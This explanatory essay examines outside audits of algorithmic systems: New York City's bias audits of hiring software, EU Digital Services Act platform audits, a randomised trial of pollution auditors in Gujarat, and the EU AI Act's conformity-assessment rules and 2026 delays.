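# Independent periodic audits of high-risk AI systems, and what auditors cannot learn from opaque models

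## New York City's yearly audits of hiring software

Large employers commonly let software score, rank or filter job applications before a person reads them. New York City was the first place to require regular outside audits of such software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers to screen applicants with such software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results online. The council passed the law in November 2021, and the city has enforced it since 5 July 2023. The audit is simple, requiring only a few divisions on a table of past applicants. Because the results are public, outsiders have been able to check what the audits yield.

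### What the law asks for

The law covers any "automated employment decision tool", meaning a process built on machine learning, statistics or AI that gives a candidate a score, category or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limited that phrase to three situations in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023): the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. A score that counts for 40% of a decision, alongside an interview that counts for 60%, is therefore not covered, but the same score would be if it counted for 60%. Early screening counts as a decision, but searching a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply does not, according to the department's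 *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a list of questions and answers for employers.

The employer or employment agency, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for making sure the audit is done. The vendor may still commission the audit, and several employers may share one if each has either given the auditor its own data or never used the tool before.

An auditor counts as independent if it can judge impartially and has had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool. During the audit, it also must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. The city keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no licence. The employer or vendor normally hires the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls this arrangement an external audit and reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the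 audited organisation has not hired.

Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website the date of the latest audit, where the data came from, the number of applicants and the results for each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date it first used the tool. It must keep this information posted until six months after it last uses the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that software will assess them.

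The law sets modest fines of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. The *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* in the Rules of the City of New York sets the usual amounts at $375 for the first violation, then $1,350, then $1,500.

None of these duties depends on the audit's result, and the law sets no pass mark. Local Law 144 allows an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups to publish the results and keep using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but other bodies enforce it.

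### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of sex and race.

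US federal agencies have long applied a "four-fifths rule" to hiring procedures of every kind. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8, and it would fall below the threshold if one fewer woman advanced. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, describes the rule as a rule of thumb, not a legal test. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but doesn't set a threshold.

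Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, and compares those shares in the same way. The median is a convenient but somewhat artificial cut-off, since an employer with 2,000 applicants for ten jobs cares about the top of the list. Two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

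In the city's own example of a scoring audit, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 and white applicants as a whole have 0.58, but these low ratios carry no consequence, and the rule presents the example simply as a correctly executed audit. Some groups are also very small. There are only 12 Asian women, and two other groups have four members each. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, however many people are in it. A group of four out of 168 therefore stays in, while a group of 1,900 out of 100,000 can be dropped.

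### When applicants do not state their sex or race

Auditors need to know which group each applicant belongs to for the calculation, and many applicants decline to say. The rule leaves these people out and requires the auditor to report how many there were. The city also forbids auditors to guess sex or race from other data.

How much could the missing people matter? Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), used a simple way to bound the answer. Take one group with *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Assume that all *x* belong to this group. At worst none of them advanced, and at best all of them did, so the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

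*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Dividing both ends by the rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio. In the example, let a further 20 applicants have left the question about sex blank, and suppose that all were women. The women's rate then lies between 40/120 = 0.33 and 60/120 = 0.50, and their impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.0. The published figure of 0.8 is compatible with perfect parity and with a clear breach of the four-fifths rule. As the blanks increase the range soon becomes useless:

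| Applicants of unstated sex | Lowest ratio for women | Highest ratio for women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 1.60 |

(A ratio above 1 means that women would be the more selected group, and the men's ratio would then be the one to look at.)

The method holds the men's rate fixed, although some of the missing people could be men. This makes little difference in this example, since the worst split of the 20 missing people, with five men who all advanced and fifteen women who all failed, gives 0.664 instead of 0.667. Assuming that every missing person belongs to one group is a bigger simplification, and it affects how to interpret the study's headline figure.

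### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. There is no central register, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' own websites. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one type of position. Eleven auditing firms had produced them for 31 organisations. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although nearly all of those use applicant-tracking software of some kind. (Such software need not fall under the law, so the gap is suggestive at most.)

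In 83% of the audits, sex or race was missing for some applicants, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. As published, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. For the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, the bounds above show that 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8 in the worst case. If the applicants with missing data have the same mix of groups as the others, the share falls to 28%. The 70% is therefore better read as the share of ratios for which the published information cannot rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule than as an estimate of how many tools breach it.

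An audit must normally use records of real applicants, but the auditor may use "test data" if there are too few records for a statistically significant result. The city has not defined statistical significance or specified what test data should look like. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Those scores had no connection with the tool or with anyone's race, so any differences between groups were due to chance. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

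Audits based on real records were also hard to interpret, because employers may pool their data and readers often cannot tell how much of an audit concerns the company that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of HireVue tools that apparently shared the same underlying results. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 by definition, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used as the point of comparison.

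Evidence that employers repeat the audits each year is also patchy. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools or posted a new report where it was hard to find. Some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the first report. The rule allows this because its one-year limit applies to the age of the audit, not the age of the data. Few reports identified the version of the tool, so a change in the ratios from one year to the next could reflect a new model, new applicants or a new choice of data. Some employers also replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so anyone tracking those tools over time needs a saved copy of the old report.

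### Employers that publish nothing

The 44 reports come from companies that decided the law applied to them and then complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looked at employers in general. In October and November 2023, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

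The 95% of employers with no audit report that researchers could find are not necessarily breaking the law. An employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted its report where nobody finds it. It may also have decided that its software does not "substantially assist" its decisions, which it is free to do without telling anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, because only the employer knows whether the law applies. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

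In a follow-up survey, 23 of the 26 employers that answered said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such hiring software elsewhere but had avoided using it for jobs in New York.

In interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Yet in the reports published by then, only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below the rule's threshold of 0.8. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios for two groups, though its reasons are unknown. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold poor results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for a year of non-compliance at $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could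 become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more.

Nine in 386 is far lower than the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues reported, partly because the first figure counts individual ratios and the second counts audits with at least one low ratio. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, about 30 to a report. The later sample was also much larger, and it suggests that quite a few employers are willing to publish unflattering numbers, so withholding cannot be the only explanation.

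### Enforcement up to the end of 2026

The department did not seek this job. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then its commissioner, told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and would keep to an "education-first approach". The department had received few complaints.

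In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review that judged the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also called the city's 311 helpline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department.

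Timko and Schmidt give a fuller account in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. They say the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. One test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer supposedly at fault. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. So the department had checked only companies that had already come forward, and the 17 possible violations were among the more compliant employers.

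The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better, get technical help from the city's technology office and monitor the annual deadline. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had listed.

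That refusal matters more, I think, than the ten acceptances, because applicants rejected by software usually do not know that software was involved and so cannot complain about it. An employer that believes the law does not cover it has no duty to say so. Better routing of complaints helps only when someone has noticed a problem. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it may do so and rarely does. The law lets the city go to court to correct any violation and does not make a complaint a condition.

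Little specific to the law seems to have followed in 2026. As of August, the department's public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amended rule or enforcement case and still had a notice that enforcement would begin in July 2023. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public this year. The department itself has changed more. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes ten months under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, favors enforcement, and has more money and staff. The firm expects the department to act more aggressively in general, but it is unclear whether this will include hiring software.

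### A first step, or a certificate of very little

Defenders of the law can point out that almost everything outsiders know about these tools' measured effects on different groups in New York comes from reports that exist because of the law, including the evidence of the reports' own defects. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call the law an important step towards standard independent audits and a precedent for other places. Their firm, Eticas, sells such audits, so their support is unsurprising, but they also write frankly about the weaknesses. The city's elected Public Advocate, in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), likewise treats the law as a first in the nation and argues for further rules.

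Critics of the city's audits say that readers take a posted audit as proof that the software is unbiased. Some vendors encourage this belief. Gerchick and colleagues quote one that credited its audit with ensuring that its screening features were free of "any biases". They also describe an auditor whose published reports include verdicts of "passed" but, as far as they could find, none of "failed".

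If everyone has acted honestly, such an audit shows that someone without a significant stake in the employer or vendor calculated impact ratios within the past year, using data the company supplied. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by another's. It does not measure accuracy, because it is calculated without information about who would have done the job well. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would score close to 1 for every large group, but it would be worthless. A low ratio may come from the tool or from differences among the people who applied, and the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

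Local Law 144 also doesn't require the auditor to have access to the software. A table of past outcomes is enough to comply. If the table contains errors or the company has doctored it, the ratios will be wrong too, and the procedure is unlikely to reveal it. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor should have at least black-box access, which means it can submit inputs of its choice and see the outputs. An auditor of hiring software could then submit the same résumé twice with only the name changed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators repeat the full audit for a small random sample of audited systems.

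The law's backers also hoped that applicants would read the audits and avoid employers with bad results, but this hope has the least support. Students who had trained for the task and knew what to look for mostly failed to find a report in half an hour, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision.

It seems fair to call the audits a "first step" toward publication, but not a "certificate" of anything. Several of the defects would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register each audit with the city before using the tool, that old reports stay online, and that auditors publish the ratio with the range of values it could take given the missing data. None of this requires access to the model. These changes would not fix null compliance, though, because an employer that considers itself outside the law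 would have nothing to register. The city would also need employers to declare which screening software they use and why they think it is exempt, which neither the law nor the 2023 rule requires.

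## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union, and who pays the auditor

Unlike New York's hiring law, the European Union's Digital Services Act does not let the largest companies decide for themselves whether it covers them. The Act, passed in 2022, governs how online services deal with illegal and harmful content. The European Commission, the EU's executive, keeps a public list of "very large" platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each service on the list must be audited at least once a year, so outsiders know which reports should exist. According to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 25 services had to be audited in 2025, including TikTok, Booking.com and Wikipedia, and 23 had published an audit report by December.

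The audits cover much more than algorithms, but they include a yearly review of recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos or products each user sees.

### The audit year

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament adopted in 2022, requires large online platforms to pay for an audit of their compliance with all their duties under the act's third chapter. These duties include answering reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements, protecting minors, and assessing the "systemic risks" their services create, for example to public health or elections. The audit also covers any voluntary codes of conduct the platform has signed.

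The platform also picks the auditor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024), which sets out the procedure, makes the platform responsible for checking that its candidate is competent and independent. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so in the next 12. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

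EU rules entitle the auditor to far more than New York's table of past applicants. The platform must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, testing environments and premises, and make its staff available for questions. This amounts to full documentary access, meaning access to a company's data, code, records and staff, and the wording seems broad enough to cover the models themselves.

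For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied, "positive with comments" means it complied but could improve, and "negative" means it did not comply. The auditor must have reasonable assurance of its conclusion, which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor that cannot reach that level must explain why.

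A negative conclusion carries no penalty. The platform has one month to reply, stating how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or why it will not follow them. It must publish the audit and the reply within three months of receiving the audit. It may black out confidential passages in the public version but not in the Commission's copy. The Commission can use an audit when it investigates a platform, but it bases its fines on its own findings (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

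The second audit report from X (2025), formerly Twitter, covers the period from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. The auditor adopted it on 1 September, X replied the same month, and the report became public in late November, when some of the conduct it covered was 15 months old.

### Checking the controls

The first audits followed ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard's techniques. The auditor can inspect documents, code or settings; watch employees carry out a procedure; ask managers how it works; get confirmation from a third party; or repeat the procedure independently to see whether it works as documented.

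Auditors often apply these techniques to a company's controls, the internal rules and checks meant to keep it compliant. Suppose a platform requires two engineers to approve every change to its recommender system. To test this control, an auditor might pick 40 changes and look for two signatures on each. A substantive test would instead examine the outcome, such as what the system shows a 15-year-old after an hour of watching dieting videos. All 40 changes could have both signatures even if the system recommends extreme diets to that user, because the engineers may have approved the changes for increasing viewing time.

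Auditors have good reason to check a large platform's controls, since nobody could review every decision it makes. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, compares platform auditors to financial auditors, who examine a bank's procedures for spotting suspicious transactions rather than every transaction. But Solarova and colleagues point out that checking controls assumes a fairly static system, in which a control that works today will still work tomorrow. A recommender system keeps learning from new data and treats each user differently, so an auditor who checks one account on one day learns little about other days or accounts.

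Under the delegated regulation, auditors must always test the platform's controls and analyse whether it complies with each duty. They must test the algorithms only if they have "reasonable doubts" or consider such tests necessary. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, asks how an auditor could not have reasonable doubts about recommender systems, given what researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have reported. Yet in its first audit of YouTube, the accounting firm EY declined to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contained similar statements.

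Holznagel also found that auditors avoided interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ruled out legal interpretation, and EY's audit report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, the act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven violations in a year, followed by a 24-hour block. Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. An auditor who works this way checks whether Facebook follows its own reading of the law. Auditors do this partly because the delegated regulation requires them to base their criteria on information from the platform, including its benchmarks. But they may criticise those benchmarks, and the "positive with comments" opinion exists partly for that purpose.

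### Fewer negative conclusions, same overall opinions

KPMG counted the results of the first two rounds of audits. It competes for this work and audited TikTok and AliExpress in the first round, but its figures come from public reports, so anyone can recount them.

| | First round (19 reports) | Second round (23 reports) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusions per duty: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions per duty: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
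| Conclusions per duty: negative | 11% | 6% |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The share of negative conclusions almost halved, but 19 of the 23 reports still had a negative overall opinion. The explanation is a strict rule in the delegated regulation, under which a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. KPMG's charts show about 80 separate duties for a platform that is not a marketplace. If each had the same independent chance *p* of a negative conclusion, the chance of a report with none would be:

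(1 − *p*)^80

With *p* at 11%, about one report in 11,000 would have no negative conclusions. With *p* at 6%, it would be about one in 140. *p* would have to fall below 1% for half of all reports to have none. In practice, negative conclusions cluster on certain platforms, so a few reports do have none. The overall opinion is therefore of little use to readers, since a platform that sends some notices late gets the same result as one that fails at half its duties.

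The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, but their improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The three percentages for each round add up to 100, so they leave out every duty on which the auditor reached no conclusion. An auditor who replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion therefore improves the average. The second round also included four new platforms. The auditors of Wikipedia and the adult site Stripchat gave one opinion per article of the law, which KPMG then counted for every duty within that article. This may exaggerate Stripchat's perfect score and Wikipedia's decline from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform.

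The average also combines large changes in both directions. Negative conclusions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to contest it. On the duties covering recommender systems, they fell to zero from between 13% and 25%, depending on the duty. KPMG reports that platforms now disclose the main factors behind their recommendations, although many still explain poorly how much each factor counts. It also found that no platform's controls over these systems were mature enough for an auditor to rely on them alone.

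Platforms must publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each EU language in which they use it, and auditors found that some had not done so. The delegated regulation's preamble suggests that auditors could reproduce these figures independently, which would be a much stronger check than confirming that the platform published them.

Better audit results do not necessarily mean better risk management. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own risk reports from the same two rounds and found no meaningful change in how the platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate. The third round, for 2025–2026, adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation to the audits, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits*. Based on the timetable of earlier years, the third-round audit reports were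 due around the end of November 2026. KPMG published its last count in January, so a comparable one is probably still some weeks away.

### Why Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion

In the second round, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave neither platform an overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open into them. The practice began in the first round, when EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties. Albert traces it to the European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. The group advises auditors in many cases not to judge a duty the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

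An investigator may well know more than an auditor, so the argument about evidence has some merit. But an auditor never has all the evidence, and the law requires only reasonable assurance. EY itself stated that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that expressly allows auditors to leave duties under investigation out of the audit. The article does let an auditor explain why it was unable to audit something, so the legal question may depend on what "unable" means. As of late 2025, the Commission had not formally taken a position. In practice, independent scrutiny is missing where the regulator already suspects a violation. In about one in six second-round reports, auditors reached no conclusion on the main duties to assess and reduce systemic risks.

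Auditors did not even treat the investigations consistently. KPMG found that X received no negative conclusion on any single duty but still got a negative overall opinion, because of the number of open investigations. That is hard to square with the delegated regulation, which makes an overall opinion negative when at least one conclusion is. (KPMG also names Stripchat and Snapchat as the only platforms without negative conclusions, so its own account of X is not entirely consistent.)

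### The same duty, tested three ways

Solarova and colleagues compared four first-round audit reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and looked at three duties that concern algorithms. KPMG audited TikTok, and EY audited the other three platforms.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let users change how the system recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the option | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not establish that the option had worked throughout the period |
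| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, with no figures | Accepted the age that users give | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an investigation |
| Do not target advertising by health, politics or other sensitive data | Checked that advertisers cannot select such categories | Relied on contracts that make others responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocks forbidden keywords |

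These methods test different things, and none is plainly wrong. A keyword filter can block the word "diabetes" while the system still identifies diabetics from what they watch and buy. The methods for Facebook and YouTube differ even though the same firm audited both. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they said they could not assess something, while auditors of other platforms gave positive conclusions on claims without supporting statistics. If that pattern holds more widely, auditors who say what they could not assess make their clients look worse.

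In *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, Chapman (2025) found that auditors also varied in how they tested users' control over recommendations. Facebook's audit appears to have been largely a desk exercise, while YouTube's compared actual outputs, which Chapman considers the most robust approach. X's auditor planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to carry them out. Checking that an option exists does not establish that it works. According to campaign groups that Holznagel cites, Facebook users could switch off profiling, but the setting did not persist. EY did not mention this as a problem.

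Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, so the missing statistics may exist in confidential annexes. They also could not check whether the auditors did the work they described.

### Simulated users

As a complement to these audits, Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with automated accounts that behave like users. This requires only black-box access, so an outsider can do it without the platform's help. In their example, one group of accounts claims to belong to people aged 14 to 17 and another to people aged 18 to 25. Both groups have the same mix of interests (such as gaming or fitness), genders and EU countries. Each account first builds up a viewing history that fits its interest, then uses the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days. The auditor counts how many advertisements match the account's interest. If the "minors" do not see significantly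 fewer of these than the "adults", the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

That last step is unreliable because, with few accounts, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance, and the test would then wrongly count against a platform that obeys the law. A platform may also show a gaming advertisement next to a gaming video because of the video's subject, without using a profile of the viewer. A better test would set the number of accounts in advance, high enough to detect a difference of a given size, and would vary the accounts' viewing histories while keeping the current video the same.

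The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Each platform needs its own software, which has to be maintained. Simulated users behave less naturally than people and cover only a small part of what people do, and earlier studies of this kind have been hard to replicate. The method also cannot show whether a platform has a competent complaints team or keeps proper records. But it addresses the biggest gap in the control-based audits because it observes what the system actually recommends, over weeks and for different kinds of user.

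### An auditor that the client can replace

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the industry guidance. It judged whether X had met its duties on systemic risk even though the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023, and it was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on those duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the matters the Commission was investigating.

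Albert suggests that this may be a sign of "audit capture", in which auditors come to depend on the companies they examine. The sequence of events is suggestive, but it is only one case, and X's motive is inferred. AliExpress also changed auditors, and the act's ten-year limit shows that lawmakers wanted some turnover. X still received a negative overall opinion. The case does show that a platform can replace a critical auditor after one year, and the act does not require it to give a reason, as other auditors know. Three firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

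### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 factories over two years and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under different rules. Each of these factories was randomly assigned an auditor. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent engineers repeated a random sample of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their figures had been.

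Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms. The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the biggest polluters accounted for most of the reduction.

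The trial changed how auditors were appointed, paid and checked all at once, so it does not isolate the effect of each change. Still, it is strong evidence that auditors respond to whoever controls their next contract. There is little reason to expect accountants or AI specialists to behave differently, including those at the firms that will audit AI developers.

The EU could pay auditors centrally. The Commission already charges each designated platform a yearly supervisory fee of up to 0.05% of its worldwide net income, and a similar levy could pay for audits, although lawmakers would have to amend Article 37. Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors, while the EU has about 25 platforms and a handful of large audit firms. Some of those firms may be ineligible because they sell the platforms other services.

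Back-checks, or repeat measurements, require something measurable. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some of what auditors examine on platforms and in AI systems can be checked in a similar way. A regulator could send test reports of illegal content and time the replies, or recalculate an error rate on the same data. It could also repeat whole audits for a random sample, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggested for hiring software. But no instrument can show whether a platform assessed its risks to public debate "diligently", and two honest auditors could easily disagree. Even a simple measurement may not be repeatable a month later if the company has retrained the model.

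The Gujarat auditors also had a different fault from the one critics find in the platform audits. They knew how to measure particulates but reported false numbers. Holznagel, Chapman, and Solarova and colleagues complain that the platforms' auditors accept the client's definitions, look at documents where they could run tests, and give no assurance about the algorithms, though they do not accuse the auditors of inventing results. An auditor paid from a central fund would have less reason to please the platform, but the present rules would still allow all three practices.

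## Logs, declared accuracy and repeat audits under the EU AI Act

An auditor can complete a platform audit without testing any algorithms. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), the EU's main law on AI, deals with individual AI systems and should give auditors better evidence. It will require companies that make high-risk systems (those that could seriously harm people's safety or rights) to build in automatic logs, declare the systems' accuracy, and carry out a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before selling them. But none of these duties applies yet, and for most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the company assesses its own system.

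### New dates

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show that they comply were late. The European Parliament voted for the delay in June 2026 by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), appeared on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

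The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit and border control. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once the standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers fixed the dates instead, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

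Systems already on the market have much longer to comply. A bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 need not meet the requirements until someone significantly changes the system's design, and the supplier may keep selling the same model to other banks. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect, but systems already in use may not have to comply by then.

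At least one of the amendments to the Act makes a substantive change by adding outside audits. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nevertheless calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive.

### Which systems get an outside check

The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit, health insurance and welfare benefits), policing, migration and border control, and courts and elections. A system in one of these areas can fall outside the high-risk category if its provider (the company that makes it or sells it under its own name) concludes that it does only minor or preparatory work and does not profile people. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system in an EU database. New York does not require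 either step of employers that consider themselves exempt.

For seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses its own system. It confirms that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) meets the Act's requirements. It also examines its technical documentation and confirms that it developed the system as documented. No outsider takes part, and nobody issues a certificate. Hiring software therefore needs no outside audit under the AI Act, although it needs one every year in New York.

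The exception is biometrics, which includes face recognition at a distance, emotion recognition, and software that sorts people by traits such as ethnicity. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards (technical standards the Commission has officially recognised) or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs an outside assessment by a notified body (an organisation that an EU state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments), as VDE, a German engineering association, explains. The harmonised standards are late, so biometric providers need an outside assessment until the standards exist and they can follow them instead.

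For AI in products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body. The original Act let that body examine the AI's data and test the system, but did not apply the Act's rules on periodic audits to these products. The 2026 amendment extends those rules to them. The European Parliament and Council call this a "technical correction" in their preamble, but it brings repeat outside audits to a large class of products. Machinery is an exception because lawmakers took it out of the Act's main rules, and the Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

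| System | Who assesses it before sale | Periodic outside audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider | No |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies the standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Only if it uses a notified body |
| Biometrics, in all other cases | A notified body | Yes |
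| Medical devices and other regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires | Yes, if a notified body is involved |

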